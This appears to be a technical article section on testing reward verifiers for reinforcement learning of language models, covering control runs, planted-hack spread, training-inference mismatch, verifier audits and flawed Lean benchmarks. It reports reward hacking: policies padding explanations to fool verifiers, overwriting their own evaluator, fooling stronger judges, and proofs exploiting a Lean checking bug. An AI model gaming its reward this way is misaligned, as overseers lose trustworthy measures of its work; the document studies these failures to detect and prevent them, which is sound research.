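The newest experiments suggest that neither leaked answers nor model strength fully explains why random rewards improve scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems and saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. One version started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Because the problems were new, their answers can't have leaked, although the model may have seen many similar problems. Mao and colleagues then trained that version and a slightly earlier one on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the rollouts, it gained 13.7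 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

The cause is still unclear. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One version of the model still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, it never passed 23%. This suggests that training strengthened a general way of working rather than knowledge of particular answers. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be as shallow as producing answers more reliably. Contamination and the template probably explain much of the original MATH-500 result, but they don't explain these gains.

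### Four control runs

A developer can see how much of an improvement depends on the verifier by doing four extra training runs, each with a deliberately altered reward. This doesn't require settling the dispute.

| Reward in the control run | Result to expect from a sound loop | Meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Much less gain than with the real reward | A similar gain means that the improvement is not evidence of a good verifier |
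| Format only | A gain limited to what better layout can add | A similar gain means that the real reward may have taught little beyond layout |
| Reversed (wrong answers score 1, right ones 0) | Accuracy falls | The reward may not reach the weights, or the test may not measure what the reward changes |
| Real reward plus a bonus for a planted hack | The hack spreads | The update may not work, or the policy may never produce the hack |

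The random control needs several seeds. In Mao and colleagues' eight runs on the version that gained 26.8 points, four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four barely moved on average, so a single run could have shown either result. The developer should also fix the number of steps in advance, because choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy would give the control information about the right answers.

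The reversed control has the clearest expected result, because reversing the scores reverses every advantage. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic runs, it quickly destroyed the model's accuracy. Rewarding incorrect labels can't replace this control, because it rewards one particular wrong answer and gives every other answer zero. On MATH-500, rewarding incorrect labels raised the score. All four controls work best on problems that the model can't have memorized.

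### How fast a planted hack spreads

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers a model for the planted-hack control. Llama 3.2 1B had to write short texts that met visible rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. A hidden bonus rewarded any text that contained a chosen word, usually "silver". With w as the weight of the bonus, the total was

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

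The experiments varied how often the model used the word before training, how hard the visible rules were, how their scores combined, and what the system prompt said. Each run had 100 steps. One run cost $0.64 and took half an hour.

Rarer words took longer to spread. In stories about an ancient forest, "forgotten" started in 7.8% of outputs and reached half in 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% when the run ended. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no rarity makes a hack safe goes too far, because a policy can't learn from a bonus it never receives, and even a word at 0.16% turns up about once in every five batches of 128. The result still extends Egashira and colleagues' experiment, whose trigger phrases all started above 5%.

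The visible task also mattered:

| Visible reward | Progress on the visible task | Steps until half the outputs had the word |
|---|---|---|
| All nine rules must pass | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule must pass | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over nine rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

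The hack spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. In both cases every rollout gets about the same visible score, so the bonus accounts for most of the differences in reward within a group. Prime Intellect therefore describes hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as reward design. Wong and colleagues found more hacking on harder problems, and these runs suggest that very easy problems carry a risk too. Each setting has only one figure, so small gaps, such as 47 versus 51 steps, may be chance. The word still reached half the outputs in every setting, so an achievable task delayed the hack but did not prevent it.

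Two attempted defences backfired. One banned words containing the letter "v", which ruled out "silver". This made the visible task harder, and the hack spread more easily. The other was an instruction not to write about metals. With it, the hack took over at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because the instruction exposed the model to related words. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the hack also took over earlier, at step 53 instead of step 66.

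Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover. For a reward of 0 or 1, variance is highest when half the outputs earn it, so this peak gives no early warning. Changes in how often other words appear may be more useful when the hack is unknown. Rewarding "Tuesday" made "iron" 20 points more common, because the model began to write a different kind of story.

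### One model with two sets of probabilities

Most training systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they organize the arithmetic differently, so their rounding differs. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which one program assigned a probability of 1 and the other assigned 0.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the policy must choose between two tokens, and the sampling program gives each a probability of 0.5, while the training program gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A hundred samples will contain about 50 of each, but the policy as the trainer computes it would have produced 40 and 60. The data are therefore off-policy, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one in training. The trainer can correct this by weighting each sample by its own probability divided by the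 sampler's:

$$50 \times \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 40, \qquad 50 \times \frac{0.6}{0.5} = 60$$

The token ratios multiply over a long answer. If each of 5,000 tokens had a ratio of 0.999, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 0.007. Real ratios fall both above and below 1, so the errors partly cancel, but the mismatch still tends to grow with length.

The ordinary GRPO ratio can hide a mismatch between the sampler's probabilities and the trainer's. In many systems, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, so the numerator and denominator come from the same program and the ratio starts at exactly 1, whatever probabilities the sampler used. To detect the mismatch, a tester has to record the sampler's own probabilities.

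Yao and colleagues address the mismatch with truncated importance sampling, which applies the weights above but caps them so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate an update. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared this with changing the number format. Most training uses BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, an older format of the same size, it is about 1.001. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

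The comparison used 1,460 maths problems that the starting model solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. With a sound trainer, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them, so a run that stays below about 95% suggests a fault in the trainer rather than problems that are too hard for the model. This test is a good positive control for any update procedure. The table gives peak accuracy on these problems, with a range where results differed between two training libraries.

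| Method | Format | Peak accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% to 84% | Collapse |
| GRPO with capped weights for each token | BF16 | 82% to 88% | Later collapse |
| GRPO with one weight per answer, dropping extreme ones | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain importance weighting | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also kept runs stable in other model families and in a 30-billion-parameter model. But the largest value it can represent is about 66,000, so values in very large models may exceed its range.

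In Qi and colleagues' runs, the mismatch grew before every collapse, so it may serve as an early warning. This alone doesn't show that the mismatch caused the collapse, since a failing policy might also produce tokens on which the two programs disagree. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a trainer whose two sets of probabilities agree exactly for comparison, and finds that mismatch alone is a significant trigger of collapse.

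### Rollouts from an older policy

Training is also off-policy when the sampler's weights are out of date. In Prime Intellect's software, the sampler generates the next batch while the trainer is still working on the current one, so that neither has to wait. A long rollout can span several updates, so its first and last tokens may come from different versions of the policy. The software labels each token with the policy version that generated it and excludes tokens that are too old from the update.

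A tester can separate staleness from rounding by sorting the mismatch by token age, as this software does in its logs. Tokens from the current version show only the numerical mismatch, so any mismatch in them is caused by the two programs. If only older tokens show a mismatch, the sampler has fallen too far behind.

The rule for discarding tokens needs testing too. Prime Intellect's default rule drops a token when its probability has changed by more than a set amount, such as 0.3. IcePop, an alternative, drops it when the ratio of the new probability to the old falls outside the range 0.2 to 5. Only IcePop drops a token that goes from 0.001 to 0.01, and only the default rule drops one that goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Switching between these rules therefore changes which behaviour the policy can learn from old rollouts.

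Clipping may matter more here than any reweighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping is much more essential to GRPO than importance sampling, because it limits the size of each update. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs without clipping, a distilled Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with random verifier noise in which restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. A comparison of verifiers that also changes the clipping therefore can't show which change caused the result.

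### Updates that change nothing

A training run can finish normally without changing the model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found that an off-the-shelf GRPO library had saved checkpoints byte-for-byte identical to the starting model, and that its gradients had been zero throughout. The results would have looked as if the model couldn't learn the task or the verifier was harmless.

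They wrote their own trainer, which checks after the first step that the gradient is not zero and that a weight has changed. It also stops after 25 consecutive groups of identical rollouts. Adapters are small sets of trained weights added to a fixed model, and a name collision once caused a run to silently load an adapter made for Phi onto a different model, Qwen. Each adapter now carries the name of its base model, and the loader checks that name.

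The simplest test is to compare the weights before and after an update in the trainer, the saved file and the sampler. If the weights change in the trainer but not in the sampler, the copying step has failed. The test batch needs a mixture of scores, because equal scores produce no update even when the trainer works correctly. In one of Arunkumar V and colleagues' runs, the trainer skipped 137 of 150 steps for this reason. Rounding can also hide a real update. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of one millionth usually disappears. The comparison should therefore use the trainer's full-precision copy if there is one.

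Replaying a fixed batch tests whether the update moves probabilities in the right direction. The tester saves a few rollouts, assigns them invented advantages, takes one small step, and measures their probabilities again. Rollouts with positive advantages should generally become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Flipping the signs of the advantages and starting again from the same weights should reverse these changes. If every advantage is zero and the loss has no other term, such as a KL penalty, the probabilities should not change.

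Comparing token probabilities tests the sampler against the trainer. The tester gives both programs the same weights and the same finished rollouts. Qi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, because other settings change the sampler's probabilities and create a mismatch that isn't a fault. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a page in the manual of another training library, describes how to log the comparison without altering the run. One of its measures is the effective sample size, computed from the importance weights w:

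$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\right]}$$

Equal weights give 1. The weights of 0.8 and 1.2 in the two-token example give 0.96, so the update still uses nearly all the data. If one sample in ten had a weight of 10 and the rest had a weight of 0, the result would be 0.1, and the update would depend on a tenth of the data.

The optimizer needs its own test with a correct reward and several seeds. Arunkumar V and colleagues first trained with a group size of four and no limit on the size of the gradient. On one seed, the score fell from about 0.73 to 0.401 even with an exact verifier. With a verifier that made random errors, it fell to 0.083. After they halved the learning rate, doubled the group size and limited the gradient, the run with the same noisy verifier ended at 0.678. They changed these settings together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered,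 but the noisy verifier alone did not cause the collapse.

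## Why a verifier that passes every test on a checklist may still be wrong

Suppose a developer runs every test described so far and nothing fails. There are still six reasons for doubt:

1. A checklist contains finitely many cases.
2. Training searches for outputs that score well, including ones that are not on the checklist.
3. The policy's outputs change during training, and the verifier's error rates can change with them.
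4. The reference check that supplied the right verdicts may itself be wrong.
5. The verifier's criterion may not express what the developer wants.
6. A verifier that judges every output correctly can still lead to bad training once a trainer uses its scores.

A finite checklist is a problem mainly because training searches beyond the cases it covers and the model's outputs keep changing. However long the checklist is, a wrong reference answer, a wrong criterion or a poor match between the verifier and the trainer can each make the verifier wrong.

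### What 1,000 clean cases rule out

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 wrong outputs independently from some distribution, and the verifier rejects them all. If its false-positive rate on that distribution is ρ⁺, the probability of this result is (1 − ρ⁺)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on ρ⁺ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-\rho^+)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^+ = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

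With n clean cases, the limit is about 3/n.

A run that draws 512 tasks at each of 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per task, produces 4,096,000 rollouts. If 0.1% of them are wrong outputs that earn a reward, the run rewards 4,096 errors. A verifier could make no mistakes on 1,000 test cases and still reward that many. A tester would need about 12 million test cases without a mistake to show that the run would reward less than one error on average, even if every rollout were wrong.

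Real test cases are often not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight rollouts of the same task, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. Suppose the 1,000 cases are eight rollouts for each of 125 tasks, and false positives have the same correlation. The usual correction for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 7 × 0.53, which leaves the equivalent of about 212 independent cases and raises the limit to 1.4%.

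The limit also applies only to the distribution that the test cases came from. Passing every test on mutated answers is weak evidence that a verifier will correctly grade the answers the policy writes at training step 400, unless the two sets of answers are similar.

One good objection is that some checks cover every case. Arunkumar V and colleagues compared two programs for analysing access rules on all 124,416 possible inputs and found no mismatch, so that result has no sampling error. But this works only for a component with a small set of inputs, and a language model's replies are free text, which is too varied to test exhaustively.

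The other objection is that 4,096 errors may do no harm. That is about eight errors among the 8,192 rollouts in each step. If the errors have nothing in common, they will hardly affect training, since Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model learned arithmetic well from a checker that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers. If they share a form, eight per step may be enough to start an exploit. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a rewarded word appeared in 0.16% of outputs at the start and in nearly half of them after 100 steps. A test with 1,000 clean cases can't show whether the remaining errors share a form.

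### What training finds, and what changes on the way

Training searches outside the checklist, but only among outputs the policy is likely to write, so some of the leaky test suites and planted biases described in earlier sections went unexploited.

A policy's search for exploits can also succeed late, after a period that looks safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its early attempts failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, so an audit at that point would have found little. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

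A fixed verifier's error rate can still change. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward came from a majority vote among rollouts. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority. Training makes answers agree more often, so wrong answers match a wrong majority more often too. A change in the mix of tasks can have a similar effect. In another study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest, so its overall error rate depends on which problems the policy can solve.

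Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence here is incomplete. For verifiers with a trusted reference answer, they offer only a hypothesis that errors grow as the policy changes. Errors can also shrink. In one run by Arunkumar V and colleagues, a language-model judge overestimated the policy's answers by about 0.15 at the start and by only about 0.04 at the end.

### An experiment with an exactly known reward

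In most studies, the "true" score comes from another fallible check. Arunkumar V and colleagues avoided this by choosing a task where a program can compute the right score. In this task, access rules allow or block a software agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

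A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to find every minimal reason by brute force. Precision is the share of features cited in an explanation that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of features in the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. The true reward is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or misstating the decision.

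The researchers then built seven kinds of faulty verifier. One scores only whether the cited features are sufficient, a common stand-in for a good explanation. It doesn't penalize irrelevant features, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when they are added. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the faulty verifier gave it 1.00.

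Before training, they audited each verifier on short texts with known citations, including faithful explanations, partial ones and ones padded with every feature. Their main measure was the selection error, the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two texts a and b whose true rewards differ, with ties counting half:

$$s = P(\tilde r_a > \tilde r_b \mid r^*_a < r^*_b) + \tfrac12\,P(\tilde r_a = \tilde r_b \mid r^*_a < r^*_b)$$

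A verifier that gives every text the same score has a selection error of 0.5, the same as choosing at random. The audit also recorded whether the verifier's scores were, on average, too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier and measured its true quality on 96 requests under rules it had not seen in training. Its true quality before training was 0.731. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two random seeds.

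| What the verifier scores | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True quality after training | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
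| Exact reward, each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Exact reward for rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Exact reward, but similar features count as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Exact reward, with a language model reading the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

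Arunkumar V and colleagues group the results into four outcomes. The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall verifiers by padding. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the unseen rules reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations got slightly shorter as they cited more features, so plotting their length would not have revealed the hack.

The verifier that checked only the decision gave the policy little training signal. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight rollouts usually scored 1, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Random misreading weakened the signal but did not lead to reward hacking. The remaining verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were far off. For example, the verifier with one rule missing gave scores of 0.619 and 0.458 at the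 end of training, well below the true quality.

### How far an audit before training can predict the result

This experiment is also the best argument against the pessimistic view of checklists. The audit predicted the kind of failure using only 60 requests and no policy. A high selection error with an optimistic bias pointed to hacking, a high selection error with a pessimistic bias pointed to dilution, and a low selection error pointed to little harm. A short pilot run that measured how often all the scores in a group were equal identified the starved case.

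In one case, the audit predicted the outcome of training better than the researchers' intuition did. The language-model judge overrated the first explanations in training, so the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it. But the audit had found that the judge ranked texts well, and in a single run, the trained model matched models trained on the exact reward.

The size of the damage was another matter. From the original runs, they fitted a formula in which the loss of true quality is proportional to s times u, where u is the share of steps that give a signal:

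$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\,s\,u, \qquad \beta = 1.81 \text{ (optimistic)}, \quad \beta = 0.77 \text{ (pessimistic)}$$

The researchers then repeated the experiment with different training software. For the sufficiency verifier, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, but the loss in the first repeat run was 0.084. Across ten repeat runs with various settings, the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested whether the size of the trained adapter or the numerical precision of the model and adapter explained the difference, but none of these did.

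The claim that optimistic verifiers do more damage also needs some care. In the original runs, the sufficiency verifier and the one that misread features 15% of the time had similar selection errors and did similar damage. The optimistic slope is steeper in those runs only because the formula also counts steps that gave no signal. The repeat runs support the claim more directly. On two seeds, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093 with the sufficiency verifier, but only 0.018 and 0.012 with the misreading verifier.

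The audit is itself a checklist. It gave the sufficiency verifier a high selection error because it included padded texts, which the policy learned to produce. Without those texts, the verifier would have looked much better. So the experiment shows that measuring rankings is more useful than measuring accuracy, and that a checklist can predict a failure if its author thinks of the right behaviour, but it doesn't show how to find a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

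The setting was also narrow. All the models had about 4 billion parameters, several results come from one seed, and the task was to explain decisions under access rules. Even the exact reward depends on a pattern-matching program to extract the citations. The researchers checked this program with a language model rather than with people.

### When the policy fools the reference as well

Most developers have no exact reward and rely on a stronger judge as the reference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this approach on tasks without an answer key. One set of judges supplied the training reward, and a stronger "gold-standard" judge assessed the trained policies. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the training judges gave verdicts without reasoning, policies hacked them regardless of the judges' size, as the gold-standard judge's assessments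 revealed.

Policies trained against judges that reasoned first were rated highly by the gold-standard judge, partly because they had learned to fool it too. Given enough training, even a policy as weak as Llama-3.1-8B found adversarial patterns that worked on much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

An imperfect reference is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the verifier. GPT-4o, for example, exposed the gibberish hack in Huang and colleagues' run even though it overrates stock phrases itself. In the study of reasoning judges, the training judges worked well only after learning from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, which probably gave them some of the same blind spots. A reference that works differently from the verifier, such as running a program or asking a person, should share fewer of its blind spots. The same applies to the strict checkers that fuzzing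 studies treat as ground truth.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even an exact score can reward the wrong thing. Arunkumar V and colleagues also tested their models on five real access policies from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest true reward, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for models trained on the exact reward. It cited almost every feature, so its recall was 0.965, which outweighed its low precision on these policies. The differences are within the margin of error, but F1, though computed correctly, was the wrong criterion here because it couldn't separate the model that had learned to pad from those trained on the exact reward.

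Formal proof is the hardest test of this premise because the checker makes so few mistakes. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search statements for common mistakes and ran them on 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs reported 4,833 findings and, for 398 of them, produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample to the statement or a proof that its assumptions contradict one another.

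Many findings in the larger number are only warnings, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the number is not a count of errors. The certified findings are also uneven. ProverBench accounts for 208 of them, apparently because its files declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A model could "prove" such a problem by citing the axiom.

Some faults come from Lean's arithmetic, in which every operation has to return a value. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. The identity a − b + b = a is therefore false in Lean for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because 0 + 3 is 3. Other faults come from translation. One ProofNet statement left out the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. A CombiBench statement had assumptions that contradicted one another, so anything followed from them. The formal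 version of another problem included the original's inequality but left out the case where the two sides are equal.

For example, an AI system called Aristotle found a valid but trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124, one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version turned out to be weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found the proof.

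A statement that is too weak raises a prover's score by making success easier, while a false one lowers it by making success impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

In a reward loop, an unprovable statement usually just wastes computing time, because every rollout fails. It becomes dangerous if there is a way around the kernel, because only a rollout that cheats can then pass, and GRPO gives a lone pass the largest possible advantage. One such way existed in Lean versions before 4.20.0, where a bug in the search command `apply?` could cause Lean to report success for a proof that the kernel had never properly checked. At least three published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement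 learning, relied on this bug.

The best reply is that a formal statement is far shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on getting it right. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took great care to do this in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they translated the main results of 50 recent research papers into Lean by hand, and mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each translation. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for remaining errors and for any surprisingly easy proof or disproof.

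The AI audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written because the paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem fails when a logarithm equals zero. A literal translation of those seven would have been wrong, so the translators had to work out what each author meant.

By early October 2026, nobody had reported another mistake after these corrections, although AI provers had produced accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. The lack of new reports is encouraging, but the dataset had been public for less than two months and had received far more attention per statement than a training set of thousands of machine-translated problems could get. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had merged 511 corrections by the same date.

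AI audits may make this work much easier. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on known translation errors, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Browning and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for the newer models, so it's unclear how much human checking a large dataset would still need.

### Correct verdicts that lead to bad training

A verifier can also score every output correctly and still fail to help a model learn the task. Arunkumar V and colleagues trained a model on the real access policies with the exact reward. The model already did well on them before training, and in most groups of rollouts every rollout got the same score, so 85 of the 150 steps gave no training signal.

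Impossible tasks have the same effect. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial websites for training web agents, and at first only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Automated checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%, but about one task in twenty was still impossible, and a correct verifier will fail every rollout on those tasks.

The rule that turns verdicts into rewards also matters. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one assumption from each of several thousand theorems to make false conjectures, and trained Qwen3-4B to disprove them. The model writes a counterexample as a line of Python. A small program then checks whether the example satisfies each remaining assumption and whether the conclusion fails.

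Researchers trained two models with different reward rules that used the same checks. One rule gave partial credit for each assumption that a proposed counterexample satisfied, and the other gave credit only when the conclusion failed. Both models found valid counterexamples for 50% of the test conjectures. But on 347 true theorems in the style of the training prompts, the model trained with partial credit recognised 34% as true and the other recognised 65%. Tests of the verifier could not have revealed this difference, because both rules used the same verifier.

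The second rule is also flawed because, as Zouak and colleagues write the formula, it gives the full reward whenever the conclusion fails, even if the example violates an assumption. After training with this rule, 59% of the model's test answers made the conclusion fail, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. About 9% would therefore have earned the full reward without solving the task, even though the checks behind the reward were accurate for them.

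These faults are arguably in the task set or the reward rule rather than the verifier. The distinction matters for repairs, because a better verifier would not have helped in any of these cases. But a developer who wants to know whether a reward will teach the intended task has to test the task set, reward rule and verifier together.

### Fresh test cases and real outputs

Two studies from October 2026 tested their verifiers in ways that avoid some of these problems, and both found few errors.

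*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3,000 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific program's behaviour from examples. The verifier runs the agent's program on hidden inputs and compares the results with the original program's. To tune the verifier, the researchers altered correct results in many ways, such as changing a number slightly or deforming a 3D shape. After tuning, it rejected all 28,808 wrong results and accepted all 7,065 right ones.

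They then froze the verifier and wrote new kinds of alteration for 100 tasks. People who didn't know the verifier's decisions also judged 200 of the new cases. The intervals here treat the cases as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

| Test | Wrong results accepted | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations used for tuning | 0 of 28,808 | 0% to 0.01% |
| New alterations | 3 of 800 | 0.08% to 1.1% |
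| New alterations that people judged wrong | 2 of 100 | 0.2% to 7% |

The verifier's error rate on the new alterations was 0.38%, about 36 times the upper limit from the tuning set. The 3/n rule bounds the error rate only for cases like those tested, and the researchers had adjusted the verifier until it passed the tuning cases. Two of the three new errors were circuit measurements that were off by one unit but within the verifier's relative tolerance, much like the large off-by-one answers that Xin's audit found. Even labels fixed by design are not always right, since people disagreed with four of the 200 that the researchers had assigned in advance.

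These error rates are low, but they were measured on altered versions of correct results, not on a policy's own work. The study used the verifier only to select successful attempts for fine-tuning, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so the verifier was not tested against a policy that could learn to exploit its weaknesses over thousands of updates.

Zouak and colleagues audited real outputs. They had planned to write tests for their verifier programs by hand but gave up because the programs use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but correct on the examples that arise, which made judging the code slow and largely subjective. Instead, one of the researchers independently judged 177 of the trained models' counterexamples. The verifier was right about 173 of them (97.7%). Two of its four mistakes were among the 101 counterexamples it had accepted. The researchers traced none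 of the four to a faulty verifier program and found no sign that the policy had learned to exploit one.

The "2%" in these two studies refers to different things. Li and colleagues measured the share of wrong results that the verifier accepted, while Zouak and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The second figure depends on how often the policy is right, so it would rise if the same verifier graded a weaker policy.

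Hand-written tests can include a padded explanation or an empty reply before any policy has produced one, while audits of real outputs can reveal habits that no tester imagined, but only after the policy has started to show them. New alterations, written after the verifier is final, show whether its good results depend on the cases used to tune it.

A clean audit is fairly strong evidence against common exploits. If 5% of the rewarded answers came from an exploit, a random sample of 101 would include at least one such answer with a probability of 99.4%. At 1% the probability is 64%, and at 0.1% it is only 10%. An audit of this size can therefore rule out a widespread hack at that point in training, provided the person reading the answers can recognise it. It can't rule out a rare hack that is about to spread, so developers need to repeat the audit on new outputs as training continues.
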